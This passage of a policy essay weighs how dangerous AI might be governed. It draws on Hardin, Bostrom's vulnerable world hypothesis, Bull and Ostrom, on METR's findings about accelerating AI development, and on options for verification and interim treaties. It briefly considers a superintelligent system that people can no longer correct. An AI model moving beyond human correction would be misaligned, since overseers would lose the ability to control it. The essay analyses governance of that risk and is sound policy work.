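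An extra year or two would be worth having, because the fastest treaties have taken about that long. Governments agreed on the land mine ban within 14 months of Canada's invitation, and diplomats took 15 months from their first meeting to agree on the text of the cluster munitions ban. That would probably be enough time for a treaty on reporting AI accidents, and perhaps for a framework convention. But the UN took three and a half years to get from a resolution calling for a conference to the Stockholm Declaration, and the cascades in the table of norms lasted between 15 and 55 years. No slowdown that anyone in the industry has proposed is nearly that long.

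To gain two years, the companies would have to work at half their present speed for four years. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, so halving the pace would return the company to its earlier rate of progress, which few people at the time thought slow. Nothing in METR's report suggests that Anthropic had slowed down by the end of October.

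How to slow AI depends on why it has sped up, and the evidence about that conflicts. METR is confident that the acceleration at Anthropic didn't come from a faster increase in computing power for training. If so, a cap on the size of training runs might not prevent much of it, and the companies would have to limit how they use AI in their own research, which is harder for outsiders to see. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, limits on spending or computing power would do more. Anthropic redacted evidence that could help settle the question, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

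A slowdown would also have to hold among companies that stand to gain by breaking it, and the redactions are a small example of that problem. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic will give six METR staff much the same access to its premises and researchers as employees have, but at the company's discretion. OpenAI has proposed that laboratories track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development, which would at least let governments see how much time they have.

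## Can dangerous AI be controlled without a world sovereign?

The fastest broad norm took 75 years to form, while the slowdown that AI companies have discussed would gain a year or two. Some writers would therefore give somebody the power to compel everyone rather than rely on norms. Thomas Hobbes made the basic argument in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that people without a government could escape mutual violence only by submitting to a sovereign, a ruler with final authority over them. Several American writers made similar arguments about the environment in the 1960s and 1970s, and in 2019 Nick Bostrom made one about dangerous inventions.

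### Hardin, Heilbroner and Ophuls

The biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the proceeds from selling it but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else. With a hundred herdsmen, he bears about a hundredth of the damage, so adding the cow is profitable. The others reason the same way, and together they ruin the pasture. The same reasoning applies to pollution, because a factory owner saves the whole cost of cleaning his waste and suffers only a little of the harm.

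Hardin did not expect appeals to conscience to help, and he pointed out that nobody tries to stop bank robbers that way. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His examples were taxes and parking fines, which people accept because a voluntary system would reward those without a conscience.

Others went much further. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the economist Robert Heilbroner doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices that limits on growth required. He expected authoritarian governments to impose them, though he disliked this conclusion. The political scientist William Ophuls had already published an essay titled "Leviathan or Oblivion?". In *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977), he argued that liberal democracy depended on an abundance that was ending, and that the planet needed a government strong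 enough to coerce states.

Hardin's argument doesn't require a world sovereign. A majority can agree to tax itself through a parliament, and states can agree to penalties in a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's ban on buying CFCs from countries that stayed out was mutual coercion that states agreed to without a world authority.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

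His example is an alternative history in which an atomic bomb could be made from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the alternative history, secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have found the method, and a government could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would have had both the desire and the means.

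Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, and they have no reliable way to cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that there are always a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

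Bostrom describes four ways for a technology to be a black ball:

- **Easy nukes.** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough.
- **Safe first strike.** A few powerful actors gain strong incentives to do something devastating, as they would if whichever side launched its missiles first could expect to survive.
- **Worse global warming.** Very many people profit from an act that does slight damage each time and ruins civilisation in total.
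- **Surprising strangelets.** A technology has a hidden danger, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet.

AI could contribute to several of these. Bostrom groups a race to build superintelligence with the dangers that incentives create, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless developer.

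His general remedy is extremely effective policing within states and strong governance above them. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. For governance, he says that in theory a single dominant superpower would be enough, if it could impose safeguards on everyone else in an emergency.

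Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and doesn't claim that these remedies would be desirable overall. He acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anything better. He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason for strengthening both kinds of control.

Critics question how strong that reason is. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy mass destruction and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe.

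Bostrom would reply to the second point that having few willing attackers doesn't give much protection. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. We don't know whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers matters only if the number needed lies between the halved number and the original, a range of about 0.3 of a power of ten. If our uncertainty spans three powers of ten, the risk falls by about 10%, and if it spans six, by about 5%.

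### Bull's defence of the states system

The international lawyer Richard Falk made an earlier version of the case for world authority in *This Endangered Planet* (1971), arguing that a world of separate states could no longer meet basic human needs. Bull (1977) replied in "The Obsolescence of the States System?", a chapter of *The Anarchical Society*, that violence, injustice and damage to nature are older than the states system, and that people would have to struggle against them under any political structure. He thought states were the foundation of whatever order the world had, and that abolishing them would remove that foundation without removing the disagreements that made cooperation difficult.

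Humphreys (2017) points out in *Bull's Political Vision* that the judgements behind Bull's defence were provisional. They concerned the years up to 2000, and Bull worried that the society of states was in decline. A technology that a small group could use to kill billions might reasonably have changed his mind.

A world sovereign would also be hard to create. States could create one by consent, but governments that trusted one another enough to hand over their armies could probably also agree on AI inspections, which are a much smaller concession. One state could instead impose it by force, but the attempt might start the kind of war that the sovereign was supposed to prevent. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes renewed academic interest in world government and quotes the political scientist Alexander Wendt's view that it is "inevitable". Even if he is right, it is unlikely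 to arrive before dangerous AI systems do.

### Ostrom's conditions

Hardin assumed that only private ownership or government coercion could save a commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom checked this against actual cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the high pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half of the fine. The villagers also owned fields privately, but they kept the pasture in common for centuries without ruining it.

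Hardin admitted in 1988 that he should have written about "the tragedy of the unmanaged commons", according to World Socialist Movement's *Uncommon Tragedy*, a hostile account that quotes him. Ostrom also described commons that failed, and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones shared, few of which frontier AI meets.

| Condition in lasting commons | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Few companies can train the best models, but thieves could copy them |
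| Rules that suit local circumstances | Technical rules go out of date within months |
| Most people affected can help to change the rules | A few governments and companies decide |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Some outside evaluators have access, at the companies' discretion |
| Penalties that start small and increase | States have agreed on none |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | The United States and China have proposed an incident channel |
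| Outside authorities let users organise | No authority stands above the states to stop them |
| Several layers of organisation for large resources | National institutes belong to a small testing network |

Ostrom's cases were also small, with at most about 15,000 users, and each lay within one country. In a 1999 article in *Science*, she and four colleagues listed obstacles to applying the lessons globally, including the number and variety of people involved, the speed of change, and the need for every state to agree. They also noted that we have only one planet to experiment on. Villagers who overgraze one pasture, by contrast, can learn from the mistake and move their herds.

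Ostrom's evidence therefore refutes the claim that people need a ruler to share something dangerous or scarce. It suggests which arrangements to build for AI, though it doesn't show that rivals can control it. Monitoring is the most promising arrangement, because a company or government will restrain itself more readily if it can see that others are doing the same.

### The environment as a test

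Environmental history since 1968 is a fair test of these arguments. No world state arose, but governments accepted a shared duty to protect the environment, passed laws and signed treaties. They protected the ozone layer well and the climate poorly. Falkner observes that the environmental crisis may call the states system into question, but that no alternative is available. The record supports Bull on that point. It also supports Hardin's distrust of voluntary restraint, since the ozone treaties had trade penalties and the Paris Agreement has none.

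Heilbroner's expectation that authoritarian governments would do better looks wrong. A government that nobody can criticise can easily impose sacrifices, but it can also easily hide its mistakes. The Soviet government diverted rivers to irrigate cotton, and the Aral Sea had shrunk to roughly half its area by the time the Soviet Union broke up. East Germany founded an environment ministry early, then made its pollution data secret in 1982.

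Cheating on the ozone treaties did not ruin the ozone layer, although Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* claims that "a single nonangel in the commons spoils the environment for all". In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using it to make insulating foam. The Chinese authorities acted against the producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The treaty survived and the ozone layer suffered only a modest setback, because the damage accumulated slowly and air-monitoring stations could detect the emissions.

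### Which AI risks allow for mistakes?

Partial control is good enough when harm builds up slowly and somebody can notice it in time. Bostrom argues, for example, that governments can punish polluters for emissions afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Fraud, disinformation and much cybercrime are similar. They could do great damage, but a government that fails to stop one case can still tighten the rules for the next.

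Limits on military AI can tolerate some cheating, as long as no secret programme is large enough to give one side a decisive advantage, but it is hard to know how large that is. Inspectors can count missiles without making them useless, but Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, note that cyber weapons get nearly all their value from secrecy, so listing them would destroy that value.

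A pandemic virus designed with AI leaves far less room for error. Bostrom describes a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. He thinks that if such a weapon existed, civilisation would probably last no more than a few years, and it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack safeguards.

Imperfect barriers could still prevent most attempts. An attacker might have to get past the model's refusal to help, a DNA supplier's checks and a laboratory's security. If each barrier stopped nine attempts in ten, and the barriers failed independently, only one attempt in a thousand would succeed. In practice more would succeed, because a skilled attacker who defeats one barrier is more likely to defeat the others.

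Controlling a superintelligent system may leave no room for mistakes. Nobody knows how capable such a system would have to be before people could no longer correct it, so developers could cross that point without warning. Partial controls that lower the yearly risk would still help a great deal. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% every year. The chance of getting through 75 years, the time the norm against colonial rule took to develop, is 0.98⁷⁵, or about 22%. If partial controls cut the yearly risk to 0.5%, that chance rises to about 69%. Over ten years, they raise it from about 82% to 95%.

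Partial control is therefore reasonable for a short dangerous period, but it is a poor permanent solution because a nearly one-in-three chance of catastrophe over 75 years is intolerable. The interim arrangements have to keep getting stronger.

A world sovereign would not remove the risk. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that yielded fifteen megatons instead of the expected six or so, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Rivalry did not cause that mistake, and Bostrom's category of hidden dangers covers cases in which even perfectly coordinated people would go ahead because they misjudged the risk. A single authority building superintelligent AI could make the same kind of mistake, and there would be nobody outside it to object.

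### What could hold in the meantime

Domestic law is the quickest place to start. Because frontier AI development is so concentrated, the American and Chinese governments could regulate nearly all of it without a new treaty. They could require companies to test their models, guard them against theft and report accidents. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. These measures would protect people even if a model leaked.

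Emery-Xu and his co-authors think national standards work better for the use of AI than for its development. A government that slows its own developers fears that another country's will overtake them. This is where an agreement between the leading states would help, and they describe four possible forms:

1. A regime like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a few states keep the technology, stop it from spreading and accept rules on its use.
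2. Limits on development, which states or an international body verify through intrusive inspection.
3. An international monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI.
4. The dominance of one state that has gained a lasting lead.

Only the non-proliferation model has a strong precedent among powerful military technologies. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers limiting the development of such a technology when they had no ready substitute. The 1972 limits on missile defences come close to being one, but each superpower still had its own missiles to deter an attack. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring because nobody else could lawfully build such systems. But it would take more sovereignty from states, which was one of the problems with the 1946 American plan for atomic energy.

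The first agreement should therefore probably cover measures that rivals already want. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if terrorists obtain a model that can design a virus. Both could promise to protect their most dangerous models from theft, offer them to users only through remote access, and tell each other about accidents. Neither would have to give up a lead. But these measures would do little about a race to superintelligence, so limits on development would have to follow, and there is no good precedent for those.

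Verification would be easier if inspectors watched machines rather than people. Emery-Xu and his colleagues point out that software and data are easy to copy, while the supply of advanced chips passes through a few chokepoints. Monitoring large data centres would intrude on private life far less than Bostrom's tags. But it would not show how companies use AI in their own research, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this matters too.

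Institutions can be worth building before the norm behind them is deep, partly because, as Spandler argues, organisations change norms. Bostrom also points out that a danger may leave only hours or days to respond once it becomes obvious, while negotiations can take decades. An inspection method that engineers have already tested, or an emergency contact that officials already use, would be ready when a shock made governments willing to do more, as the draft rules on nuclear accidents were in 1986.

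Standing powers are dangerous too. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that a surveillance system used scrupulously for years could still fall into the hands of people who would turn it against the public. Any interim body should have narrow powers, a fixed term that governments must vote to renew, and a duty to publish its decisions.

### The case against a club

An agreement among a few states and companies would give more power to those who already have the most. Alexander Astrov, writing for E-International Relations, traces the idea of great power management to Lord Castlereagh, Britain's foreign secretary at the Congress of Vienna (1814–15). Castlereagh recommended treating smaller states with respect while the great powers kept control "without openly assuming authority to their exclusion". Smaller states would give a sort of approval to decisions the great powers had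 already made.

Astrov also discusses Ian Clark's argument that the great powers need only one another's consent, which puts them in a nearly sovereign position over everyone else. A club for AI could become a world sovereign in this way. It would decide who may build the most powerful technology, and its members would have a strong incentive to present rules that benefit them as safety measures. Companies inside it could use the rules to keep out competitors. Governments left out of the 2009 Copenhagen climate deal raised similar objections.

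The best reply to this objection is that the club's rules should bind mainly its own members. A country without frontier AI loses nothing and is safer if the United States and China agree to inspect each other's laboratories. The objection is much stronger if the club forbids others to develop AI while its members continue, which is a defect of the nuclear non-proliferation bargain.

Other states could also have a role from the beginning. The club could report to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, admit any country that accepted its rules, and include outside experts in inspections. In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull similarly advised great powers not to formalise their special status and to meet some of the demands of weaker states. Countries would probably also need an incentive to join, as they did with the ozone treaties. The obvious one is access to useful AI systems and computing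 power, which the leading states currently treat as an advantage to protect.
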